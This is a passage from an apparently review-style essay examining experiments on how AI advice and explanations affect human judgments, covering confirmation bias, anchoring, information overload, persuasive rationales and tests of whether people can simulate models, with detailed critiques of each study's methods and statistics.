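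The difference between confident and unconfident beliefs could also easily be due to chance. The extra weight for agreement was 0.30 for confident beliefs, which was statistically significant, and 0.11 for unconfident ones, which was not. The difference of 0.19 has a standard error of about 0.12 if the two groups of beliefs are treated as independent.

The last task was to price one flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern city where prices depend on different things. Nobody had any help with this flat, and the AI's training data did not include the city. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had put a low share of Green voters at about −613 euros per square metre and a high share at about +652. The average estimates for Chemnitz were:

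| Green voters in the district | No help earlier | Predictions earlier | Explanations earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low share | 4,752 | 5,141 | 3,140 |
| High share | 5,231 | 4,600 | 6,092 |

Participants who had seen explanations apparently applied what they had learned about Green voters to a city the model knew nothing about. The effect came from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most. They took a number about one model's predictions in two cities as a fact about flats in general, which is similar to reading an attribution as "balconies are worth 15,000".

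The size of the effect is uncertain. Each expert priced only one flat in Chemnitz, so the groups were small, and the result for a high share of Green voters was significant only at the looser 10% level. The drop of about 1,600 euros for a low share is more than twice the SHAP value, which suggests that chance exaggerated it or that the experts overgeneralised greatly. Their estimates were not significantly less accurate than those of the other groups.

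### When an estimate lies close to the AI's

Many professional judgments are numerical estimates, which can agree with an AI's estimate to varying degrees. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 image patches. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same patches again with an estimate from a real AI model. In each round, half the patches had a ten-second timer, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds.

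The experts always saw the AI's estimate with an explanation, so the study could not isolate the explanation's effect. The explanation showed the cell that the model had classified most confidently as a tumour cell and the one it had classified most confidently as a non-tumour cell. The experts could also switch on coloured dots marking the cells the model had detected.

To look for false confirmation, Rosbach and colleagues selected cases in which the expert's earlier and final estimates and the AI's estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. In these cases, for each additional point between the AI's estimate and the expert's earlier one, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's. Simple arithmetic can produce this result even if the experts did not favour advice close to their own view.

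Suppose a pathologist always moves 39% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's. If the two estimates start 10 points apart, the final estimate will be 6.1 points from the AI's. If they start 30 points apart, it will be 18.3 points away. The slope is again 0.61, although this pathologist treats near and distant advice the same way. The final estimate can therefore be close to the AI's merely because the pathologist's first estimate was.

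Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights could explain their first result, so they estimated how much weight experts gave to their own earlier estimate and to the AI's in their final answer, separately for near advice (within 15 points) and distant advice. Fixed weights should be the same in both groups. With near advice, the weights were 0.25 for the expert's own estimate and 0.60 for the AI's. With distant advice, they were 0.47 and 0.43.

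This is a much better test, but the two groups differ in more than distance. For near advice only, Rosbach and colleagues limited the analysis to cases in which the AI was more than five points off and all three estimates erred in the same direction. The second condition involves the final estimate, so they partly selected cases by the outcome they were trying to explain. This left 78 near cases and 139 distant ones, and they compared the weights without formally testing the difference.

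They also calculated how far each expert moved towards the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliance = |final − earlier| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − earlier|)

Average reliance was 0.55 for near advice and 0.49 for distant advice. The formula has a weakness when people's estimates vary from day to day. A pathologist who ignores the AI might estimate 40% the first time and 47% two weeks later. If the AI's estimate was 52%, the formula gives a reliance of 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58. If the AI's estimate was 70%, it gives 7 ÷ 30, or 0.23. Ordinary inconsistency can therefore look like a preference for near advice, and a gap of 0.06 is small enough for this to matter.

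The experts were also more confident when the advice was near (3.87 on a five-point scale) than when it was distant (3.24). Unbiased people should become more confident when an independent source agrees with them, and near advice may be more common on easier images.

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to worsen confirmation bias, but the slope fell from 0.65 to 0.56, and they concluded that time pressure had weakened the bias. A simpler explanation is that it made people rely on the AI more. People would produce these slopes by moving 35% and 44% of the way towards the AI's estimate, and average reliance did rise, from 0.49 to 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues themselves suggest that automation bias may become the stronger effect when people are short of time.

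### When people choose between answers

When people choose from fixed options, nearly everyone will "accept" advice that matches their first choice, including those who ignore the advice. Changes in their confidence, and how often they switch when the advice disagrees, are more useful evidence of whether the advice influenced them.

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, studied this with 81 laypeople and invented medical cases. Participants read about a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation, which they believed came from an AI, with a two- or three-sentence explanation. For example, the explanation might be that the symptoms began straight after a large meal, which is typical of the recommended diagnosis. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance so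 that half agreed with the participant and half did not. Participants then chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the recommendation disagreed and in 1.2% when it agreed. Average confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after disagreement. It made no difference whether the voice sounded human or mechanical. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues regard the uneven change in confidence as the clearest sign of confirmation bias, because someone who weighed both kinds of evidence equally should lose about as much confidence from disagreement as they gain from agreement.

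The average change of −0.09 points mixes two groups, because the second rating did not always concern the same diagnosis as the first. In 148 of the 324 cases of disagreement, the participant switched diagnoses and then rated their confidence in the new one. That rating was on average 0.24 points higher than their first rating of the original diagnosis. Their confidence in the original diagnosis must have fallen, but nobody measured by how much. As the probability calculation in the previous section shows, a perfectly rational person who switches can end up about as sure of the new answer as they were of the old one. In the other 176 cases, the participant kept the original diagnosis, and confidence fell by an average of 0.36 points.

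Röthlingshöfer and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the analysis using only the cases in which participants kept their first diagnosis. The gap between agreement and disagreement was still about one point. This makes clear which diagnosis the rating refers to, but the people most shaken by the disagreement were probably the ones who switched, so leaving them out removes the largest losses of confidence. A cleaner design would ask everyone, before and after the advice, how likely each of the three diagnoses is.

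Participants also took 1.8 times as long over their final answer after disagreement, which fits sound reasoning as well as bias. They gave up their own diagnosis almost half the time after hearing a short reason from an unfamiliar system, which does not fit well with any strong claim that people dismiss what they don't want to hear. Because the study did not score any diagnosis as correct, it cannot show whether switching was wise. It also had no group that heard the recommendations without reasons.

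Professionals show a similar preference for agreement. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental health professionals and psychology students read a description of a patient and made an initial diagnosis. They then received advice from a mock AI on assessment and triage (how urgently the patient needed care and what kind). Participants trusted and accepted the advice more when it matched their own diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that differed from their own judgment. Their scepticism was reasonable if they were more often right, but not if they were only more confident. The finding is about agreement with advice, so it doesn't show what effect explanations would have.

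In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested the effects of both explanations and agreement with officers' likely choices. In their experiment, 124 Dutch police officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose which of two locations to go to to cut off the suspects' escape. A mock AI recommended one of the locations, with or without a reason. In the robbery case, for example, the reason for choosing the location near the motorway was that robbers often flee that way. The researchers had learned from interviews which location most officers would favour, and counted a recommendation as agreeing if it named that location. They did not ask each participant for a choice beforehand.

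Altogether the officers completed 294 scenarios. Their average trust in the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7, was:

| Recommended location | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The one officers usually favour | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other one | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Agreement with officers' professional judgment raised their trust in a recommendation by about 0.38 points, while the explanations had no statistically significant effect. Average trust in the other recommendations was still well above the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already think. Officers may also have had good reason to trust those recommendations less. They know from experience that robbers head for the motorway, and the study had no correct answer to check their judgment against.

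The study also leaves open whether explanations affect trust. Selten and colleagues estimated that explanations raised trust by 0.13 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.40, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as that of agreement. In the table, the apparent gain came entirely from recommendations that went against the officers' usual view, where explanations are most needed, but the data were too few to establish that the effect differed between the two kinds of recommendation. The explanations were also only one sentence long, which makes the study a limited test of what explanations can do.

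### Shared mistakes

The clinical risk is greatest when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, because nothing prompts either a second look or a second opinion. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, classified the errors that can remain after a clinician has seen an AI's answer. The dermatology researchers whose data Rosenbacke reanalysed later added the one in the last row:

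| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | What the clinician does | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Stays wrong | False confirmation |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to a wrong answer | False conflict |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the wrong answer | True conflict |
| Right | Right | Switches to a wrong answer | True confirmation |

Rosenbacke asked 11 physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children. They answered alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, then with an explanation added, and talked through their reasoning at each step. Over the 330 diagnoses, more than two-thirds of all errors were false confirmations, in which the AI made the same mistake as the physician. In the interviews, the physicians engaged more with the explained advice and trusted it more. But when the AI shared their mistake, they seemed to accept its answer blindly, with or without an explanation.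 Every physician saw the explanation last, after answering twice, so some of its apparent effect may come from looking at the case again.

The two-thirds figure shows how common shared mistakes were, but not how many the AI caused, because these physicians were already wrong before they saw its answer. Similarly, the estate agent in the first section would have made the 15 mistakes shared with the AI even without looking at it. To measure the harm, researchers would need to know how often people correct such mistakes when they look at the case again without the AI. Neither Rosenbacke's physicians nor the participants in the self-diagnosis study had such a second look.

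How often people and AI systems make the same mistake matters for policy. *AI and XAI second opinion* (Rosenbacke et al.) describes a dispute between medical ethicists. Kempt and Nagel would let an AI provide the second opinion on a diagnosis unless it differs significantly from the physician's, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. Kempt and Nagel's rule would save a lot of work, but it wouldn't catch any mistake that the AI and the physician share. The case for it therefore depends on how often the AI errs on the same patients as the physician.

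Rosenbacke also reanalysed 4,512 melanoma diagnoses by 109 clinicians. AI advice led them to correct some mistakes but also to abandon some correct diagnoses, and these new errors cancelled most of the improvement. The problem was worse among the most experienced clinicians. Giving up a correct belief because AI advice contradicts it is the opposite of what confirmation bias would produce.

The *Reply to* Rosenbacke and colleagues, by the researchers who collected the melanoma data, agrees that all three types of error matter. In 3.9% of their cases, the clinician switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI had also been correct. The researchers suspect that unrealistic explanations were to blame. If so, a bad explanation can make readers doubt a correct answer they already agreed with.

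### Strengths or weaknesses first

People also form beliefs about the AI system itself, often after only a few cases. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the order of those cases matters. Participants checked whether people in cooking videos had followed a set of kitchen rules, using a tool that recognises activities in the videos. The tool was good at judging some rules and bad at others. The researchers varied the order in which participants encountered its strengths and weaknesses, and whether they saw explanations of its output.

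Participants who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but they underestimated what the tool could do. The group that made more errors therefore had the more accurate mental model of the tool's abilities, which is another case where better understanding did not lead to better decisions.

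It is reasonable to rely on a tool that has worked well so far, so the extra errors alone are not a sign of bias. The difference in the final opinions is stronger evidence of bias, because both groups had by then seen the same strengths and weaknesses, and the order of the evidence should not change the conclusion. But this difference could also have an innocent explanation, since people who decide early that a tool is poor may stop paying attention to it and so never notice what it does well.

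An earlier experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) suggests that first impressions also depend on what the user knows. They kept the accuracy of an image classifier constant and varied whether its errors came at the beginning or the end. Subject experts who saw the errors early trusted the system less for the rest of the session, while those who saw correct outputs first adjusted their trust as they went. Novices relied on the system too much because they lacked the knowledge to recognise its errors.

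## Experiments on the amount and form of explanation

Two studies from 2018 and 2019 found that giving people more information about a model sometimes made them worse at predicting its output or noticing its mistakes, and both attributed this to information overload. Newer experiments point to other causes as well: some readers find an explanation convincing even when the answer is wrong, and others hardly read it.

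### Price models with visible and hidden formulas

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its size and its distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. The groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The visible two-feature formula was:

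price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people with a hidden eight-feature model. Everyone would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

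The last flat was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at about $1.5 million because it adds the full amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see a formula corrected this absurd figure less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and all prices divided by ten, gave the same result. The evidence was more mixed for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the models overpriced by about half a million dollars. On that flat, people with any of the models did worse than people with no model.

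Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why a visible formula made people worse at catching the large error. One was overload, in which people overlooked the odd layout because there were so many numbers on the screen. The other was anchoring, in which a number already in view influences a later estimate. Participants gave their final estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those with the two-feature formula could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million. Those without a formula wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower prediction, which happened to improve their final estimates.

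In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and the disadvantage of a visible formula disappeared. Both reasons can account for this, since these people had a more sensible anchor and had looked at each flat before any formula could distract them.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only two-feature models, removed the guessing step because participants might have anchored on their own guesses. For two flats with odd layouts, half the participants saw a red "outlier focus" message, which said that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account. Without the message, people who could see the formula again stayed closer to the inflated predictions, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot be the whole explanation. With the message, people who saw the formula no longer differed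 significantly from those who did not. The difference almost vanished for one flat. Some of it remained for the other, a 350-square-foot flat with three bathrooms, and judging by the published test statistics, the reduction there could easily be due to chance.

The outlier message shows that people had been neglecting a fact in front of them, but it doesn't show why. A formula with three numbers is not much to take in, but it may have drawn people's attention away from the flat or made the price look justified. A message telling people to think again about the layout would counteract either problem. The instructions for the visible two-feature model could have made the price look more justified, because they stated that "Each bathroom is worth $350,000", which presents a number from the model as a fact about the market.

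The visible eight-feature model is a more plausible case of overload. In the first two experiments, the people who saw it were the worst at predicting the model's output, strayed furthest from its predictions on ordinary flats and made the largest errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned. The formula also subtracted money for every additional room, because the room count overlapped with the counts of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have taken this for a mistake, and people who distrust a formula will stray from it even if they understand it easily.

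### Two explanations of a game-playing agent

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested two forms of explanation separately and together. They recruited 124 students, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course, to watch an AI agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent attacked one of four areas of a map. One group saw saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of the game that most affected the agent's calculations. A second group saw reward bars, which break down the points the agent expects to gain or lose from each possible move. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The students predicted each move before they saw it and any explanation of it, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier moves.

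At the end, the students described in writing how the agent made decisions. The "everything" group gave significantly better descriptions than the group without explanations. Each form of explanation also seemed to teach something different. Eight students noticed a flaw in the agent, which expected large penalties for harming its allies even when it had no need to attack them. All eight had seen the reward bars. Saliency maps seemed to help students notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die.

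The prediction results were less favourable. At decision points 6, 9 and 11, the "everything" group did worst and the group without explanations did best. At point 6, one student without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack a particular enemy because it had the least health. A student in the "everything" group tried to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target. Better overall understanding of the agent therefore did not guarantee better predictions of particular moves. But if the four groups had been equally good at predicting, chance alone would have produced the same best and worst groups at about one of the 14 points, so three such points are only suggestive.

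The timing data are better evidence of overload. Students who saw only one form of explanation took longer than those who saw none. At every decision point, the "everything" group's extra time was greater than that of the two single-explanation groups added together. Combining the explanations apparently took work beyond reading each of them. The "everything" group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

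People can sometimes cope with several explanations. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, showed machine-learning experts a model that predicts kidney injury and gave them further explanations in sequence. The experts' performance and confidence increased. Such experts already know how to read the charts, and seeing them one after another may be easier than seeing them all at once. Some of the gain could also come from having longer to think.

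### Rationales for puzzles and for logic questions

A rationale of a few sentences seems much less likely to overload people than a set of coefficients or heatmaps. Cohen and colleagues tested rationales in three studies with science and engineering students, who earned money for each correct answer. The first two studies used visual puzzles in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern.

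In the first study, explanations made 27 students more confident but no more accurate. Each explanation was either a rationale from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a specialised vision model. The explanations did not help the students catch the AI's mistakes. In an analysis of 206 responses, they were right in 33.7% of cases when the AI was wrong, both before and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

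The second study compared five groups of 20 people, each solving ten difficult puzzles. The researchers selected puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People without AI got 24.6% right, and those with it got 53.5% to 60.5% right. It made no significant difference whether people with AI saw only its answer or also a rationale, a heatmap or the probability the model gave to each option.

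Error recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that people replaced with the right one, varied more. It was 16.2% (13 of 80 cases) with rationales and 37.5% (30 of 80) with probabilities. Error recovery did not differ significantly among the four groups with AI (p = .055). The comparison is also flawed because the rationales came from Claude and the probabilities from the vision model, and each group had its own selection of puzzles. The AI mistakes shown to the probability group might have been easier to spot.

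Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the system had used the AI's answer whenever the most probable option led the next by more than ten percentage points, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy in the probability group would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The improvement would have come from accepting correct AI answers that students had rejected, but error recovery would have fallen to 31.2%.

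For the third study, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, the rationales and the probabilities, and was again right on six questions out of ten. One group saw explanations written by people, which came mostly from a commercial preparation guide. The results reversed the ranking from the puzzles:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right AI answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
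|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language-model rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Human-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group with language-model rationales was more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. This group gave 48 more right answers out of 200 than people who saw just the answer. Most of the gain, 32 answers, came from accepting correct AI answers more often, and the other 16 came from correcting wrong ones. The students still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The advantage in accuracy is statistically clear. The evidence on error recovery is harder to judge because Cohen and colleagues print the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, which is probably a copying mistake.

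### Whether readers can check the explanation

The reversal may have occurred because readers could check the logic rationales but not the puzzle rationales. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. Readers can check a claim that an option contradicts the second sentence of the argument by looking at that sentence. To check that the shapes rotate from left to right while their number increases, they have to translate the words back into pictures and test both rules at once. Cohen and colleagues likewise suggest that written explanations suit a task that already consists of words.

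The human-written explanations are a problem for this account. They were also in words, covered the same logic questions and were at most about two sentences long, but accuracy with them was 17 percentage points lower than with the language model's rationales. So being able to compare an explanation with the question was not enough to produce the higher accuracy.

The instructions to the language models may explain more. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to choose the best option and give a few lines of reasoning for it. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to explain every option briefly. When ChatGPT-5 chose wrongly, readers could still compare its explanations of the wrong and right options, whereas when Claude chose wrongly, readers saw only the case for the wrong answer.

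The two studies used different models, tasks and instructions, so comparing them cannot settle the question. No group answered the logic questions without AI, so nobody knows how well these students could have judged the arguments by themselves. The checking account is plausible, but testing it would require using one model for both tasks and comparing a rationale for the chosen answer with comments on every option.

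### Documents, passages and rationales

Checking is the whole job for people who verify facts that an AI has extracted from documents. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people 15 such facts from three articles about endangered animals, for example where a study took place or what it recommended. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that a search method ranked as most relevant, and a third saw a rationale from a language model. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published averages:

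| | Full article | Three passages | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

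Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made very different mistakes. People with rationales accepted nearly everything, most of which was correct. They caught fewer than half of the errors, while people who saw passages caught about four in five. If half the facts had been wrong instead of 30%, the same behaviour would have given about 82% accuracy with articles or passages and only 69% with rationales.

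Overload probably doesn't explain the missed errors, because the rationale group worked fastest and reported a much lower workload than the group with the full article. Irons and colleagues think people given rationales stopped thinking critically because they didn't have to search or judge for themselves, whereas people given passages were spared only the searching.

The researchers' description of the rationales may have contributed to this. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But they had prompted the language model to justify the answer, although it sometimes produced objections to wrong answers anyway. Participants therefore had reason to treat one-sided arguments as independent checks, and they had no access to the article. The study is good evidence that a rationale can stop people from noticing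 errors, but a system that actually checked for errors might do better.

Passages also have drawbacks. People who saw them rejected more correct answers. For facts that required combining several parts of an article, accuracy was highest with the full text, although its lead over the passages was not statistically significant. In the fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants remained overconfident when they were wrong, and those who saw retrieved passages were more confident in their wrong judgments than those who saw only explanations.

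### Overload, distraction, persuasion and low effort

In all these studies, people made mistakes when given an explanation, but the mistakes can have different causes. An overloaded reader tries to use all the information and can't. A distracted reader could process the information but looks at the explanation instead of the case. A persuaded reader understands the explanation and finds it convincing. A reader who makes little effort skips most of it. Long reasoning text from a language model could cause any of these problems, and the remedies differ. For instance, making people work harder might help those who skip explanations but not those who already have too much to process.

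In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had a language model write explanations that were neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive but similar in average length. 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. They were about as accurate with each kind of explanation as with the AI's prediction alone. People followed the AI more often when they saw explanations, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

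Only the neutral explanations increased reliance significantly, and the effect seemed to weaken with the extremely persuasive ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. People don't seem to need forceful persuasion to follow an AI, and may resist it. Length alone can also make an explanation more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

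*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence that participants put little effort into reading explanations. They predicted which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the plainly wrong option, and 87% of participants did not follow it. Some may have read and ignored it, but most had probably not read that far.

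This was the easiest case in the set, and the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. In general, they took about half as long to give their final answer when the AI agreed with them. Those who answered quickly were no less accurate than the rest, so a short reading time alone doesn't show carelessness. The form of the explanation still had an effect. Spillner and colleagues presented the same feature attributions as text, as a bar chart or as highlighting in the data table. When the AI disagreed with a participant, the odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, though both estimates are very uncertain. Highlighting had no significant effect. Among participants new to AI, those who saw text switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and in 73.3% when it was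 wrong, so the text changed their answers without helping them tell whether the AI was right.

Overload is the hardest of the four to establish. No instrument measures it directly, according to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), so researchers infer it from people's ratings of their mental workload, their performance, or both. The usual theory is that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. A study needs to test at least three amounts of information to find that turning point, and most of the experiments above tested only one or two. Ratings of the explanation itself are even less specific to overload. *Explanations that backfire* attributes harm to information overload and had 573 people rate explanations with different amounts of detail on fairness, trust and understanding. Such ratings could fall because people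 had too much to read or because they disliked what they read.

Several measurements together could separate the causes. Take the flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. After people have estimated its price, the researchers could hide the screen and ask them how many bedrooms and bathrooms it had. The four accounts predict roughly these results:

| Problem | Reading time and workload | Memory of the odd layout | What should help |
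|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | High | Patchy | Less information, or more time |
| Distraction | Moderate | Poor | Pointing out the layout |
| Persuasion | Often low | Good | An argument against the price |
| Low effort | Low | Poor | Payment for accuracy |

Of these, the memory question best separates persuasion from the other possible causes, because someone who remembers the three bathrooms and still estimates $1.5 million must have noticed them. Eye tracking could show whether those who forgot the layout had been studying the formula or had barely looked at the screen.

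Researchers could also replace the explanation with irrelevant text of the same length and difficulty. If people still miss the error, the amount of material is probably the cause, whereas catching it would mean that the content of the original explanation had misled them. Spillner and colleagues warn that testing people on explanations may make them read more carefully, so the memory question should come only once, after the last flat.

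## Tests of whether people can tell what the model did

Researchers can directly test whether people understand a model by asking them questions about it that the researchers can already answer, such as what it will output or which sentence of its reasoning text affected a later one. They then score the answers against the model's actual behavior rather than how clear the explanation seemed. These scores are still easy to misread, because people can answer correctly without using the explanation, or fail because the question defines understanding in an unusual way.

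### Predicting a model from one's own beliefs

In forward simulation, people have to predict the model's answer even if they think it will be wrong. Because good models are mostly right, someone who ignores the explanation and answers the question correctly will usually match the model, so a high score may not show that the explanation helped.

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) connects this flaw with belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it is believable rather than logical. For example, "all birds are animals and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is a valid argument. The same argument about cats is also valid, but people reject the bird version more often because they know that birds fly.

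To separate the effects of beliefs and explanations, González and colleagues used two versions of BERT, an early language model. Both answered questions by selecting words from a short Wikipedia passage. One was trained normally and got about 75% of the questions right. The other got about 15% right because it had learned a rule: find the last word of the question and select the first place it appears in the passage. For example, when a question asks when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, the rule gives "recorded" instead of the 9th century.

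In the experiment, 123 online workers predicted the answers of one of the models and saw its real answer after each prediction. Some had no explanation. Others saw the ten words that mattered most according to one of two feature attribution methods. Plain gradients measure how much the output responds to a small change in each word, while integrated gradients add up these responses along a path from a neutral input to the real one. After 15 practice questions, the shares of predictions that matched the model's answer were:

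| Explanation | Sensible model | Rule-following model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |

Someone who ignored the model and always gave the right answer would have scored about 75% on the sensible model and 15% on the rule-following one. The scores of 79% and 84% are therefore weak evidence that people understood the sensible model. Those who saw integrated gradients matched the right answer 88% of the time, more often than they matched the model's answer. The results for the rule-following model are more informative, because people could not have reached 69% through reading skill alone. They also reverse the ranking of the two methods, so a researcher who had tested only the sensible model would have recommended the wrong method for spotting odd behaviour.

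Even the 69% may overstate people's understanding. The highlighted words could include the model's answer, which would let people copy it without working out the rule. The group without explanations is also a poor baseline. People in that group gave the right answer less than half the time, although they only had to find it in a short passage, so some probably made little effort or were trying to guess the model's mistakes.

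In a second experiment, 48 people saw explanations from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better. When comparing the sensible model with the rule-following one, they chose correctly 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When comparing the sensible model with a smaller one that was less accurate but not absurd, they chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients and 52% with integrated gradients, where guessing would have given 50%. About half of the comments on integrated gradients in this harder comparison complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that these words may still have reflected the model more faithfully, and that engineers might have made better use of them.

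One recommendation is to test explanations on models of varying quality and on passages with added sentences that mislead models but not people. Researchers can also use invented subjects that nobody has prior beliefs about, such as medicines for aliens.

### Judging image classifications

Another way to keep prior knowledge out of a test is to hide the name of what the model identified. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) did this in *HIVE*, a set of 19 studies with 50 online workers each. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The models classified photographs, in many of the studies by bird species, and four methods explained the classifications. GradCAM produces a heatmap for an existing model. BagNet is a model that adds up evidence from small regions of the photograph and can also show that evidence as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph, such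 as a wing, to parts of their training photographs.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the correct one, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. For birds, the results were:

| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
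|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions judged correct | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions judged correct | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Right species chosen, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Right species chosen, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But the participants were not bird experts and never saw the species' names, so they had no belief for the explanation to confirm. Automation bias is a better name, though still an imperfect one, because the participants had little to check the model's output against. Someone who assumed the model was usually right could also reasonably accept most of its predictions.

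The results also don't show that the explanations caused people to accept the predictions. The study had no group without explanations, because people with neither names nor explanations would have had nothing to judge. The agreement task does measure how well people could tell correct predictions from wrong ones. With GradCAM, they accepted correct predictions only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 3 points with ProtoTree, 18 with BagNet and 20 with ProtoPNet.

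GradCAM did much better in the distinction task, but only when the model was right. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four species the model had chosen, a form of forward simulation. When the model was wrong, participants identified its choice 53.6% of the time and the correct species only 26.4% of the time. The heatmaps gave them some idea of which species the model had chosen but didn't help them judge whether that choice was correct.

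People can misread an explanation even when it fully determines the model's output. BagNet always chooses the species with the strongest heatmap, so participants only had to find the reddest of four pictures. They did so in 50.4% of cases when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, presumably because the pictures looked so alike.

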